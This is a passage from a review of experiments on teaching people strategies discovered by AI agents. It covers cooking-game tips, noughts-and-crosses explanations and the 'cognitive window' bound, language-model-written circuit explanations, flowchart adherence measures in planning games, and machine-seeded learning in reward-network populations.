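Here k is the number of recorded games, and sᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are the situation and the player's action at step t of game i. The symbol ⊕ means that the tip ρ replaces the player's action wherever the tip applies. For example, a player might give a burger to the sous-chef and then need at best 20 more steps to finish. If giving it to the server would have let the player finish in as few as 18, a tip to use the server saves two steps at that point.

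The calculation assumes that people follow the tip and that doing so hardly changes the situations they meet later. It also assigns almost no gain to a tip that describes what most players already do, even if that tip is central to the agent's policy.

The researchers compared four groups in each version of the game. One group saw no tip, and another saw the algorithm's tip. A third saw the tip that earlier players had most often recommended from a list of 13 or 14, which included the algorithm's. The last group saw a tip from a simpler method that counts how often the trained agent takes an action, without accounting for how much the action matters.

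Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2020) predicted in *Learning Best Practices*, an early version of the paper, that people with the algorithm's tip would do better than each of the other three groups in both versions of the game, making six hypotheses in total. The main measure was the number of steps in the final round. Committing to one measure in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever round or score makes their advice look best.

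### What the tips did to performance

These are the average numbers of steps in the harder version, where lower is better and 34 is perfect:

| Tip | First round after the chef leaves | Fourth round after the chef leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 37.82 |
| "Server should cook twice" (algorithm) | 38.19 | 37.14 |
| "Server should cook once" (earlier players) | 38.26 | 37.62 |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" (simpler method) | 38.74 | 38.37 |

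By the fourth round, people given the algorithm's tip finished in 0.68 fewer steps than people without one. The difference is statistically significant but modest. People without a tip improved by 0.91 steps through practice alone, and the algorithm had predicted that its tip would save the average player 1.8 steps.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The algorithm's tip saved 0.68 steps compared with no tip, 0.48 compared with the earlier players' tip and 1.23 compared with the plating tip. The last figure is inflated because the plating tip made people slower. The earlier players' tip, which told people to have the server cook once, comes closest in the experiment to plausible but useless advice, because people without a tip did this about as often. The 0.48-step difference is therefore good evidence that the content of the algorithm's tip mattered, not just the presence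 of advice on the screen.

The averages in the appendix suggest that the algorithm's tip gave people a smaller head start than the three rounds the published paper reports. People with the tip averaged 38.19 in their first round, which is between the averages for people without a tip in their second round (38.21) and third round (38.17).

In the easier version, the algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate". People without a tip finished the last round in 23.86 steps on average. The paper gives an average of 22.5 for people who saw the tip, but its appendix gives 22.99, so the gain was about 1.4 or 0.9 steps. The appendix also shows that people given the earlier players' tip, "Strategically leave some workers idle", finished slightly later than people without a tip in all three rounds of this version, although the paper says that earlier players' tips consistently improved performance.

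### Adoption and performance

Adoption of the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds, so its average effect in the early rounds partly reflects how few people were using it. At least 19% must have followed it in the last round, because that many finished in 34 steps, which is possible only if the server cooks twice.

If low adoption were the only problem, persuading more people to follow the tip should improve their results. Bastani and colleagues tested this with another 1,496 people, all of whom were meant to learn the algorithm's tip. One group received the maximum bonus in the first two rounds after the chef left if they followed the tip, however long they took. Another read that most of the best players had used it. A third received both the payment and the message. A fourth saw an easier tip, "Server should cook once", for one round before seeing the algorithm's tip,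 and a fifth saw only the algorithm's tip.

In the final round, when players were no longer paid to follow the tip, adoption was 18 percentage points higher in the paid group than in the group that saw only the tip. It was 13 points higher with both payment and message, and 8 points higher with the message alone. Starting with the easier tip made no meaningful difference. The paid group finished about 0.4 steps sooner, but the group with both payment and message finished only 0.01 steps sooner.

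The researchers concluded that getting more people to follow the tip does not necessarily improve performance, partly because people have to adapt the rest of their play to it. The evidence for this is mixed. If each additional person who followed the tip saved the predicted 1.8 steps, an increase of 18 percentage points would improve the average by 0.18 × 1.8 ≈ 0.32 steps. The paid group improved by at least that much. The group that received both payment and the message should have improved by 0.23 steps by the same calculation, but it gained almost nothing. Differences this small are hard to measure even with about 300 people per group.

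People who saw the algorithm's tip also picked up other parts of the best policy, but some of this may follow automatically from using the tip, because a server who is busy cooking leaves more of the plating to the sous-chef. Researchers could test how much people figured out for themselves by asking them to plan a kitchen with different workers, where the same habits would fail.

The experiments show that an agent can be a source of useful advice, but they provide much less evidence about whether people can understand the agent. The researchers list eight points that a player must get right to finish the harder version in 34 steps, and the tip "Server should cook twice" covers half of one of them. The algorithm also selected the tip because it would help people, not because it summarised the agent's policy well.

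### A checklist for judging a study's design

1. **Players.** Did the researchers assign people to groups at random, and do they report how many they excluded from each?
2. **Prior knowledge.** Could untaught people already play well, or had practice taught them habits that conflict with the strategy?
3. **Time and practice.** Did every group spend as long on the task and play as many games?
4. **Comparison group.** Does it match the claim? A claim that reasons helped needs a group that knew the agent's moves but not the reasons.
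5. **Advice in general.** Did another group receive equally convincing advice with different content, and did that advice make people worse?
6. **Memory.** Did people still have the instructions during the test?
7. **Instructions and pay.** Did every group have the same goal and the same payment rule?
8. **Outcome.** Did the researchers choose it in advance, and does it measure winning? If it is a score, did only the taught group learn what earns points?
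9. **Source of the lesson.** Which parts came from the agent and which from experts? If a different agent made the same moves for other reasons, would the explanations change?
10. **The agent's contribution.** Would people have learned as much from an ordinary guide to the game?

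## How complicated a strategy people can use

A lesson can meet every point on that checklist and still leave people worse off than learning alone. Ai and colleagues found this in 2020 with the Island Game, their disguised version of noughts and crosses. Explanations of a machine's strategy helped people find two-move wins but made them worse at finding three-move wins.

### The Island Game trial

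The game has three islands with three territories each, and every territory shows one or more resources. Noughts and crosses has eight winning lines. Three of them became islands and the other five became resources. The centre square lies on four lines, one of which became an island, so it is a territory with three resources.

The disguise gave people more room to improve, but it also made the strategy harder to apply. Pairs are easy to see on an ordinary board, whereas on the islands a player has to compare symbols to find them. People might therefore be able to use a more complicated strategy on an ordinary board.

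Everyone played one practice game against a computer that moved at random. They then took the first test, which had five positions each for wins in one, two and three moves. In each position, they could choose any free territory. Next, both groups learned what a pair is and worked through nine training positions. In each, the screen highlighted two moves, and the player picked one and found out which was right. The taught group also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on the rules MIPlain had learned. For a two-move win, the explanation showed that the right move made two pairs and left the opponent with none, and that the wrong move did not. In the second test, players could again choose any free territory.

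Training was easier than the test because players only had to choose between two highlighted moves. A guess was right half the time, and players could succeed by comparing the two moves. In the test, they had to find the move without that help.

The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They analysed 58 whose first scores were close to average, which excluded people who already played well or who struggled with the screen. Half of the 58 learned alone and half saw explanations. The two groups began at similar levels, and their second tests differed by type of position:

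- **One move:** the explanations made no significant difference.
- **Two moves:** the taught group did better (p = 0.028).
- **Three moves:** the taught group did worse (p = 0.005).

The evidence of harm is statistically stronger than the evidence of benefit. Testing three types of position makes a chance difference more likely, and a simple correction for this would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the three-move result would pass. However, the paper describes this result both as a fall in the taught group's performance and as worse performance than unaided learning, without making clear which comparison the p-value belongs to.

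A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, showed no significant effect. After dropouts and the same selection by first score, it had seven taught students and only two who had learned alone, so it was very unlikely to detect an effect.

### How an explanation can do harm

Ai and colleagues think the taught players learned only part of the three-move rule. Someone who remembers to make one pair but forgets to check that the two-move rule will work after the opponent's block can choose the wrong move.

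Suppose you have a cross in the top-left corner of an ordinary board and your opponent has a nought in the top-middle square. A cross in the centre makes one pair. Your opponent has to block in the bottom-right corner, and you can then win by playing in the bottom-left corner, as in the example at the start of this report. A cross in the bottom-right corner also makes one pair, but your opponent blocks in the centre and gets a pair as well, which you have to block. The game then ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

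A player without the explanation might have avoided this by imagining the opponent's reply. The explanation may have led players to give up a slow method that sometimes worked and use only part of a better one. The trial did not test this directly, and the taught players may simply have been confused.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that a strategy helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both the length of its description and the mental work of carrying it out. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports that Donald Michie had described a similar "human window" of programs that balance how much a person must store against how much they must calculate.

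The length bound uses clauses, which are the individual rules in a logic program. Let n be the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can understand. The bound is

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates for building a clause, p is the number of available concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. To write a clause, a learner picks one of m templates and fills up to 1 + j places, one for the conclusion and j for the conditions, with any of p concepts. That gives m · p^(1 + j) possible clauses, and B is the number of ways to make n such choices. If S is the set of programs among which the taught one must be found, the conjecture is that

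E < 0 if |S| > B

where E is the explanatory effect.

For the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. The two-move rule has two clauses, which gives 32² = 1,024 possible programs. The three-move rule has seven clauses because it contains the two-move rule, giving 32⁷, or about 34 billion, possible programs. The researchers put n at two for the Mechanical Turk sample and four for the students, based on what people wrote about their moves, so the three-move rule exceeds both limits.

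The second bound concerns the cost of applying a program P to a question q. It adds up the symbols in every statement t that comes up on the way to the answer:

Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t)

A variable or a mark on the board counts as 1, and a statement counts as 1 plus the total for everything in it. A board with nine squares therefore counts as 10. The researchers compare the taught strategy's total with that of a solution that uses as few concepts as possible, which for noughts and crosses is MIGO's. If the taught strategy's total is at least as high, they predict no benefit (E ≤ 0).

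The paper does not work out these totals for whole positions, but its definitions can be applied to the position from the start of this report, with crosses in the top-left corner and the centre, and noughts in the top-middle and bottom-right squares. Suppose the player tries the bottom-left corner first. MIPlain's two-move rule then costs 72:

| Statement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Which new board gives me a win in two moves? | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
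| Which board can I reach with one move? | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| A cross in the bottom-left corner leads to this board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| The new board has two pairs of crosses | 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13 |
| The new board has no pairs of noughts | 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13 |
| The answer is yes | 1 |

MIGO's rule does not use the concept of a pair. To confirm the same move, a player must consider the move itself, the opponent's four possible replies, and at least one winning follow-up to each reply. Each of these nine moves adds 21 to the total, so the moves alone bring it to at least 189.

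The measure doesn't account for how long it takes to find pairs. Noticing that a board has two pairs counts as 13 both on the ordinary board and on the islands, where pairs are harder to see.

### Do the results support both bounds?

The results for the Mechanical Turk sample fit the conjecture:

| Win in | Clauses | Cheaper to apply than MIGO's rule? | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
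| One move | 1 | No, the rules are the same | No benefit | No significant difference |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Neither bound predicts failure | Benefit |
| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Harm | Harm |

But three results test the conjecture only weakly. It predicts when explanations will fail, so it does not strictly predict that the two-move explanation will help. The evidence for the length limit comes from a single rule that exceeded it, and any limit from two to six clauses would have given the same predictions.

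The researchers also estimated the limit from the same experiment they used to test it. They counted how many of the rule's conditions people mentioned in their written answers, but people often leave out things they know. An independent test would estimate the limit in one group and use it to predict the results of another.

The rules also differ in ways other than length. Three-move wins require a player to think further ahead, and the rule for them takes more work to apply than the two-move rule. Any of these differences, including length, could have caused the harm. It is also unclear why the number of possible programs should matter to someone reading a finished rule. Someone discovering the rule would have to search among the alternatives, but MIPlain had already done that.

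A different subset of 30 people, who explained some of their moves in writing, provides a rough check on the harm. When asked about three-move positions, those who had seen explanations got 14 of 29 right, and those who had learned alone got 15 of 29. The researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves, so these are not ordinary test scores, but there is no sign of a large difference between the groups.

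The evidence for the second bound is weaker still. The only evidence is that people showed no significant benefit for one-move wins, and a study with 29 people per group can easily miss a small benefit. A better experiment would teach MIGO's two-move rule to one group and MIPlain's to another. Both rules are short, so if only MIPlain's helped, the likely reason would be the difference in how much mental work they take.

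The trial is good evidence that the same style of explanation can help with one rule and fail with another, and reasonable evidence that it can do harm. It does not establish a limit of two or four clauses that applies to other games.

### Teaching the parts first

Teaching long rules in parts might help people learn them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested the order of teaching by asking people to sort fruit by weight, comparing two pieces at a time on a balance. Some people learned to merge two sorted rows into one before learning to sort a jumbled row, while others learned to sort first. In each group, only some people saw machine-made explanations of merging.

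The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed 79 with similar scores on a reasoning test. Those who learned merging first did significantly better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. Learning merging first also shortened the machine's sorting program from five clauses to three.

Part of the advantage may come from timing. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned to sort first did the merging tasks between learning to sort and being tested on it. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of effect is possible.

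The same idea could apply to the Island Game. A player who already uses the two-move rule without effort would need to learn only five new clauses for three-move wins. Ai and colleagues suggested such lessons as future work.

### Explanations written by language models

Explaining a rule better can make it easier to use, as shortening it can. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to have language models provide better explanations in their study of finding faults in electrical circuits. Each circuit is made of components called gates, one of which is broken, and a light bulb is off. The player can supply power at any labelled cable. The fault is before that cable if the bulb lights up and after it if the bulb stays dark. The best test has about half of the gates that could be broken on each side of the cable, although branches in the circuit can make it hard to tell which gates are on which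 side.

A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models specialised in code described the rules in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models then scored the explanations, and the researchers checked the top quarter by hand before choosing one for each of three lessons.

The scoring models gave these explanations higher scores than the templates from earlier experiments, including the Island Game. This may be partly because the models were told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, which favours longer texts. The templates were also meant to accompany pictures of the board, but the models seem to have scored the words alone. They gave low scores to wording that had helped people find two-move wins.

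High scores did not guarantee correct advice. One explanation received 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 even though it was based on the false assumption that every test simply divides a circuit into the gates before it and the gates after it.

The current version of the study recruited 150 people and compared three groups of 40 to 62 people. One group learned alone, one read the models' explanations, and one read explanations written by experts. The lessons taught people to identify which gates feed a given point, divide the suspects into two groups, and choose the best test. People saw explanations only during these lessons.

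They then answered 15 questions, five for each of three tasks:

- **Circuits:** choose the best place to supply power.
- **Waterflow:** choose where to measure the pressure to find a blocked point in a network of pipes.
- **List search:** choose which item to check first when looking for a number in an ordered list.

The waterflow task has the same structure as the circuit task, and searching a list is like testing a circuit without branches. People who had learned the general strategy should therefore have done well on all three tasks, whereas memorised facts about circuits might have helped only on the circuit task.

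The score measured how much information a test was expected to provide. If the smaller group contains a share s of the suspects, then

information = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

With eight suspects, a test that divides them four and four scores 1, two and six scores 0.81, and one and seven scores 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1. This measure is sensible but lenient, because someone who often chooses a test that divides the suspects two and six will get most of the available points. That leaves less room for an explanation to improve their score.

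The models' explanations also gave no advantage in the first version of the study, which recruited 100 people and had no group with expert explanations. Results with the models' explanations did not differ significantly from those of learning alone on circuits (p = 0.13), waterflow (p = 0.47) or lists (p = 0.15). Participants as a whole did better than random guessing, so they had probably understood something about the task.

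The explanations had to improve on lessons that were already good. People who learned alone got feedback on their answers, and in the third lesson they saw, side by side, a good and a bad way to search the same circuit and had to choose between them. The first version excluded 17 people who averaged more than a minute per question. If long instructions made people slow, this rule may have removed some of those most affected.

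The finding that the experts' explanations helped people who had started out stronger was exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for it after planning the main comparison. A new experiment would have to confirm it, because comparing several subgroups makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. Still, it makes sense that a short text would help people who could fill in what it left out.

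### Wording, length and the learner

The models' explanations may have failed because they were long and introduced unnecessary terms. The explanation for the third lesson runs to more than 300 words and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", although the learner only has to count the gates on each side of every possible test and choose the most even division. The reference answer that the experts wrote for the scoring models covers the same strategy in 38 words.

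The explanation for the second lesson also seems to contain a mistake. For a circuit without branches, it lists the gates before the test cable, C, as possibly faulty "regardless of C's test outcome". But if C has power while the bulb stays dark, all of those gates must be working. The researchers rejected other explanations for technical errors but kept this one, which shows how hard it is to check such texts by reading them.

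A person who followed that explanation exactly could do badly even if the program's strategy was excellent and easy to understand. Researchers could catch such mistakes by measuring the machine benchmark of the written instructions as well as that of the rules behind them. Someone who did not write the instructions could code them exactly as written and compare the new program's choices with the original's.

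If the instructions are correct and people still fail, the experiment shows only that these learners could not use this description after this lesson. Researchers can look for the reason by changing one thing at a time. A second group could read a shorter description of the same strategy, or learn its parts separately. If people do well with the text in view but badly without it, the problem is probably memory. Researchers could also teach an unfamiliar concept first, as Ai and colleagues did with pairs, to test whether not knowing it kept learners from understanding the rule.

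The right explanation can also differ from one learner to another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that machines that make discoveries model what the recipient already knows and adapt their teaching to it. In a strategy test, a group's average improvement can therefore be close to zero even if the explanation helped some people, because it confused others.

If several correct descriptions fail with several kinds of learner, the agent's strategy itself becomes a more likely cause of the failure. But a new concept, like the pair, might still make the strategy easy to describe. Ai and colleagues call it an open question how to show that a strategy cannot be explained.

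## Measuring whether players followed the strategy

Researchers also need to compare players' moves with the strategy, because people who play very differently can have the same win rate. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder did this in all four experiments that used the monkey game.

### The adherence formula

The simplest measure of adherence is a share:

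adherence = (actions consistent with the strategy) / (all actions)

An action is consistent if the strategy allows it in the player's current situation, even if the player got there by mistake. If the strategy allows several actions, any of them counts. A player who takes 40 actions, 30 of them consistent, has an adherence of 75%.

Players can also depart from a strategy by doing too little, such as when they stop revealing rewards too soon in the monkey game. The researchers therefore added the number of missing clicks to the number of inconsistent ones. They estimated the number of missing clicks by subtracting the player's clicks from the average number made by a program following the flowchart.

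When the largest rewards are at the top of the tree, players following the flowchart reveal top nodes until they find a 48. Each top node has a one in four chance of holding a 48, so the program makes about 3.3 clicks on average. A player who reveals one top node, finds a −24 and sends the monkey off anyway has made one consistent click and missed 2.3, which gives an adherence of 1 / 3.3, or 30%. The average is only a rough standard. A player who reveals four top nodes without finding a 48 and then gives up has also stopped too soon, but the formula counts no missed clicks because four is above the average.

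### Moves that tell strategies apart

Part of any adherence score comes from moves that almost everyone would make. Suppose someone who has never seen the noughts-and-crosses instructions makes 40 moves, and 28 of them complete or block a line, which most adults do without being taught. If the player also happens to choose a recommended square in 4 of the other 12 moves, adherence is 32 / 40, or 80%. Adherence on just those 12 moves, where sensible players might differ, is only 33%, which is a much better measure of the player's knowledge of the strategy.

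A little probability shows why only these moves are informative. To compare the taught strategy with an alternative, multiply together the following ratio for every move:

P(move | player follows the taught strategy) / P(move | player follows the alternative)

If both strategies recommend the same move, the ratio is 1, so the player's move leaves the odds unchanged, however many such positions there are. Suppose the strategies disagree in three positions, and that followers of either strategy make its recommended move 90% of the time and the other strategy's move 10% of the time. If a player makes the taught move in all three positions, the odds in favour of the taught strategy rise by a factor of 9³ = 729.

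This calculation needs a specific alternative, and researchers can compare several at once. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a tool that infers from people's clicks which of many strategies they were using. In a three-step planning task, six types of strategy made up 96.5% of the strategies people used. A tool like this can show what a player with 50% adherence was doing the rest of the time, if the researchers included the right strategy in their list.

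Without such a list, untaught players' adherence is a useful baseline. Half of the nodes in the monkey's tree are top nodes, so someone clicking at random has a 50% chance of starting with a click that the first flowchart allows.

### The four flowchart experiments

The first three experiments each used a different version of the game and compared people who had a flowchart to people who didn't. The fourth used all three versions and compared flowcharts to feedback on the monkey's route. Everyone played ten test rounds. The score was the total of the revealed rewards on the best route found, minus the cost of the clicks. Leaving out unrevealed rewards removed some of the luck.

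| Experiment | People analysed | Median adherence without and with the flowchart | Median score without and with the flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest rewards at the top | 157 | 46.6% and 74.1% | 33.25 and 36.80 |
| 2. Largest rewards at the bottom | 146 | 44.7% and 65.7% | 22.85 and 24.45 |
| 3. Equal rewards | 119 | 33.5% and 54.0% | 4.00 and 6.20 |
| 4. All versions, compared with feedback | 440 | 34.9% and 49.8% | 14.25 and 20.10 |

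Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the difference in score in the second experiment (p = 0.140).

Adherence varied widely between people, which the medians don't show. In the first experiment, 48% of those with the flowchart had an adherence above 80%, compared with 9% of the others. In the third, the figures were 25% and zero. Even with the flowchart in front of them, most people departed from the strategy fairly often.

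With machine benchmarks of 39.17, 28.47 and 7.03 points for the three versions, the gains can be compared on a common scale. The table below shows how far the flowchart moved people from the untaught group's level towards perfect adherence and towards the benchmark score. It uses averages instead of medians because the benchmarks are averages.

| Version | Share of the adherence gap closed | Share of the score gap closed |
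|---|---|---|
| Largest rewards at the top | 38% | 56% |
| Largest rewards at the bottom | 43% | 22% |
| Equal rewards | 41% | 62% |

The flowcharts improved adherence by about the same proportion in every version, but this raised scores much less when the largest rewards were at the bottom. The researchers think this is because people tend to look at the nearest rewards first even without a flowchart, which is the right thing to do in that version. They also think their sample was too small to detect a modest gain in score.

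Adherence counts all mistakes equally, which is another reason it can rise without much effect on the score. In the version with the largest rewards at the bottom, the flowchart's strategy is to reveal the three bottom nodes and stop. Suppose one player reveals a single bottom node and moves, while another reveals all three and then six more nodes. Both have an adherence of 33%, since the first made one of the three required clicks and the second made three consistent clicks out of nine. But the first can expect 17 points and the second at least 22.5, because needless clicks cost only $1 each and the extra information does no harm.

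Researchers who can calculate the value of every action can weigh mistakes by their cost. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, defined the cost of a click as

loss = (value of the best available click) − (value of the click the player made)

where both values assume the best possible planning afterwards. They used the loss to set penalties in a tutoring program, but adding it up over a game would also show how badly a player had departed from good play. It measures departures from the optimal policy, however, so someone who followed a simplified flowchart perfectly would still have some losses.

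### Following a flowchart that stays on the screen

In the first two experiments, the flowchart stayed beside the tree throughout the test. The researchers told people in the flowchart group to follow it and paid them a bonus proportional to how closely they did. They told the other group to get the highest score they could with their own strategy, and paid them 2 cents for every dollar they earned in the game.

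Adherence therefore rose partly because the researchers asked people to follow the flowchart and paid them for it. Some people may have thought the flowchart's advice was bad and followed it for the bonus. This objection applies less to the rise in score in the first experiment, because the flowchart group earned nothing extra for scoring well. But neither result shows that anyone learned the strategy, because the researchers never took the flowchart away.

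The third experiment was even more clearly a test of the flowchart as an aid. Both groups had the same training, in which they practised answering questions like those in the flowchart and used a practice chart that contained no useful strategy. During the test, only one group had the real flowchart, which they worked through question by question. The difference in results therefore came from having the flowchart, apart from the effects of the different goals and pay. Of the 149 people recruited, the researchers excluded 30 who needed at least four attempts to pass a quiz, so the results apply to people who could master the terms.

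A reminder may also have affected adherence in this experiment. Some players who tried to move before revealing three nodes saw a message warning that many people overlook nodes the flowchart allows and miss the bonus. The paper says this message went to the group without the flowchart, but its wording makes sense only for the group with the flowchart. If the flowchart group saw it, the reminder could account for part of that group's higher adherence.

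The fourth experiment compared flowcharts with feedback, an apparently more demanding alternative. After each round, people in the feedback group learned whether the monkey's first move was on the best route. If it was not, they learned which way it should have gone and had to wait before continuing. The flowchart group did better overall, and its lead lasted through all ten rounds. In the version with the largest rewards at the bottom, however, the groups did not differ significantly in either adherence (p = 0.236) or score (p = 0.937).

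Feedback of this kind shows people which route was best but not which nodes they should have revealed, so it teaches a strategy for revealing nodes poorly. Callaway and colleagues tested it in a similar game and found it no better than practice alone. On a scale from 0 (random choices) to 100 (optimal planning), people who had received feedback averaged 73.5 and people who had practised without it averaged 77.0. Outperforming the feedback group may therefore mean little more than outperforming people who only practised.

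### High adherence without knowing the game

People can follow a planning strategy without knowing that they are planning. Becker and colleagues told 42 people that they were entering a pass-code to access an alien planet. The researchers left out the monkey and did not mention that the numbers behind the nodes were rewards. Half the participants had the flowchart for the version with equal rewards, and the other half had the same strategy as step-by-step instructions. The researchers replaced terms such as "the best route" with colours, and the computer marked each node with the colours that applied to it.

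Average adherence was 68.8% with the flowchart and 85.2% with the step-by-step instructions. In the real game, the same clicks would have earned 5.5 and 6.6 points, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). A group from the earlier experiments that played the real game without help averaged 31% adherence and 4.2 points. The people given step-by-step instructions did not know there were points to earn, but their clicks would have earned 94% of the machine benchmark of 7.03 points.

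The colours helped players, who did not have to judge which route looked best. Even so, the experiment shows that high adherence and a high score together do not prove that a player knows what a strategy is for. The design made sense for the researchers' question, which was whether one set of instructions is easier to follow than another. Players could not ignore the instructions in favour of a better idea, because they did not know what a better idea would need to achieve.

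### Taking the help away

Callaway and colleagues trained people with a tutoring program, then tested them without any feedback. Their game was like the monkey's, with a spider moving from the centre of a web to its edge, where the largest rewards were. After a bad click during training, the program made the player wait and highlighted the nodes that would have been better.

To find out what people had learned, the researchers recorded one informative choice, whether the player began by looking at a possible final reward, instead of comparing every click with the optimal strategy. People who had trained with the tutor began with a final reward in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those who had practised without feedback. The two groups' average scores were 94.4 and 77.0, respectively, on the scale from 0 to 100.

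The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular change in behaviour. Starting with the final rewards accounted for a gain of 21.9 points. The rest of the tutor's effect was −4.2 points, not significantly different from zero. This links the higher score to the taught strategy much more closely than two separate averages could. But the analysis assumes that nothing else, such as greater care, led the same people both to start with the final rewards and to score well.

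The lesson also carried over to a new task, in which people planned flights with five steps instead of three, different rewards and more expensive information. Those who had trained with the tutor averaged 74.6, while those who had practiced without feedback averaged 57.5. In another experiment, the tutored group was tested a day after training and averaged 81.2. These people had no instructions to follow, so they must have remembered something they could apply to an unfamiliar problem.

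An average over a whole strategy can hide a part that people did not learn. In *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024), a tutoring program taught people a strategy for choosing between projects, and their clicks matched the strategy significantly more often than those of people without a tutor. But they did the hardest part, evaluating the current project repeatedly, in only 11% of test trials, compared with 7% for people without a tutor.

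Measuring adherence to each part of a strategy can also show that people's mistakes have become less serious. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes a task in which people should first choose a goal and then plan how to reach it. Adherence to the first part was 57% with the tutor, 40% with a dummy tutor and 16% with no tutor. Without a tutor, the most common error was not starting with the goals at all, in 77% of test trials. With the tutor, it was using too many clicks to compare goals, in 69% of trials. This second mistake is frequent but minor, because the player only pays for some unnecessary information.

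### Three measures in the reward-network study

The reward-network experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026) had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, while the other 15 were entirely human. Both groups had the same goal and the same payment rule during the test.

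Each person in a later generation practised on two networks, then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines but not which ones. In the generation directly after the machines, 90% chose a machine. After learning from their chosen player on four networks, people solved four new ones alone. Their bonus depended on how well they and their own learners scored, and nobody asked or paid them to play like a machine during this final test.

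The researchers measured how many points people earned, how often their moves matched the machines', and whether they described the strategy in writing. The scores and match rates below are estimates from the researchers' statistical models for a typical player in the four later generations.

| Measure | Populations that began with machines | Human-only populations |
|---|---|---|
| Points per network | 1,844 | 1,534 |
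| Moves that matched the machines | 77% | 58% |
| People who described the strategy after watching another player | 39.8% | 1.9% |

To check whether a person's move matched the agent's, the researchers gave the person's previous moves to three trained machines and compared the person's next move with the one most of the machines made. They compared people with the source agent itself because nobody had extracted a strategy from it. Since each comparison starts from the person's actual moves, one early difference does not make all the later moves count as mismatches.

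Most of the 58% in the human-only populations, which looks high for people who almost never found the strategy, probably comes from moves that are the same under different strategies. A player has to accept three losses of 50 points to reach the +400 moves, and can otherwise earn at most 200 points per move. With seven moves left, taking the losses yields up to 4 × 400 − 150 = 1,450 points, compared with 7 × 200 = 1,400 for avoiding them. With six moves left, the figures are 1,050 and 1,200, so it is too late to start. An ideal player who took over from someone avoiding losses would therefore disagree with them only during the first four of the ten moves. On this simplified calculation, a player who never accepts a loss would match 60% of the ideal player's moves.

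A match of 77% is about 45% of the way from the 58% baseline to perfect agreement. This is close to the 39.8% of people who described the strategy. Both figures would make sense if a little under half of the people had learned the strategy and the rest had not, but the averages alone don't show whether the people who described it also followed it.

In this game, someone who avoids every loss can earn at most 2,000 points, so a higher total is good evidence that the player accepted losses to reach the +400 moves. Few games let researchers infer a strategy from a result this way. In noughts and crosses, for example, a win looks the same whether the player set up two pairs or the opponent overlooked a single pair.

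The researchers counted a generation as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged above this threshold of 2,000 points, so one person in eight was enough. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, every later generation had such a player. In the other six, the strategy reached the generation after the machines but was gone by the last one. In the human-only populations, only one person discovered the strategy, and they passed it on to four others. "Nine of 15" is therefore a measure of how often the strategy survived in a population, and the three measures in the table better indicate how many individuals learned it.

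The advantage of people in populations with machines also shrank, from about 405 points per network in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last. Some of these learners must have learned from people who had learned the strategy imperfectly.

### What written strategies add

Players who can describe a strategy show that they know what they are doing and could tell someone else, which their moves alone cannot show. In the reward-network study, three people coded all 2,310 descriptions without knowing which kind of population each came from, and they agreed almost perfectly. Participants wrote one description before they watched another player and one afterwards. In later generations of the populations with machines, only 2.7% mentioned accepting losses before watching, compared with 39.8% afterwards, so the increase came from what they saw and did during the lesson. They could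 not have copied the words from earlier players, because the researchers did not pass the descriptions on.

Written answers can make people look more knowledgeable than they are. In the first generation of the human-only populations, the coders judged that 7 of 120 people had described the strategy, yet none of them played it successfully. Most of these descriptions were vague, such as "you have to reduce some points to gain some". These people may have suspected what the strategy was but been unable to turn it into moves, or may have written something that happened to fit the coding rules.

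Other answers understate what players learned. The one person who discovered the strategy in a human-only population wrote, "I tried to keep losing till I see the thinker green line," probably meaning the thick line that marked a large reward. A stricter coder might have rejected this description, although the player's moves leave little doubt that they used the strategy. In a more extreme case, Ai and colleagues' noughts-and-crosses players found many three-move wins but could not explain them.

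Researchers could test a written strategy by giving it to a new player or turning it into a program, then measuring how well it works. A player who followed "Accept losses for the first three moves, then go back and forth between the best two nodes" would do well in most of the networks. A player given "Reduce some points to gain some" would still have to work out when to stop losing points.

### Ten rounds of pilots

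The final reward-network task was the result of ten rounds of pilot tests. The researchers wanted a strategy that people would hardly ever discover but could learn from a machine, and their early versions failed on one side or the other:

- In the first pilot, people saw the whole network. They did not find the strategy, and they could not repeat it after seeing it.
- In the second, the researchers also gave people the strategy in writing. Only 4 out of 10 could use it or describe it.
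- In the fifth, a simpler task allowed most people to learn the strategy, but some who had not seen it also found it.
- In the sixth, the researchers hid the unexplored parts of the network, so that people could not work backwards from the large rewards. Three out of 10 understood the strategy but had trouble carrying it out.
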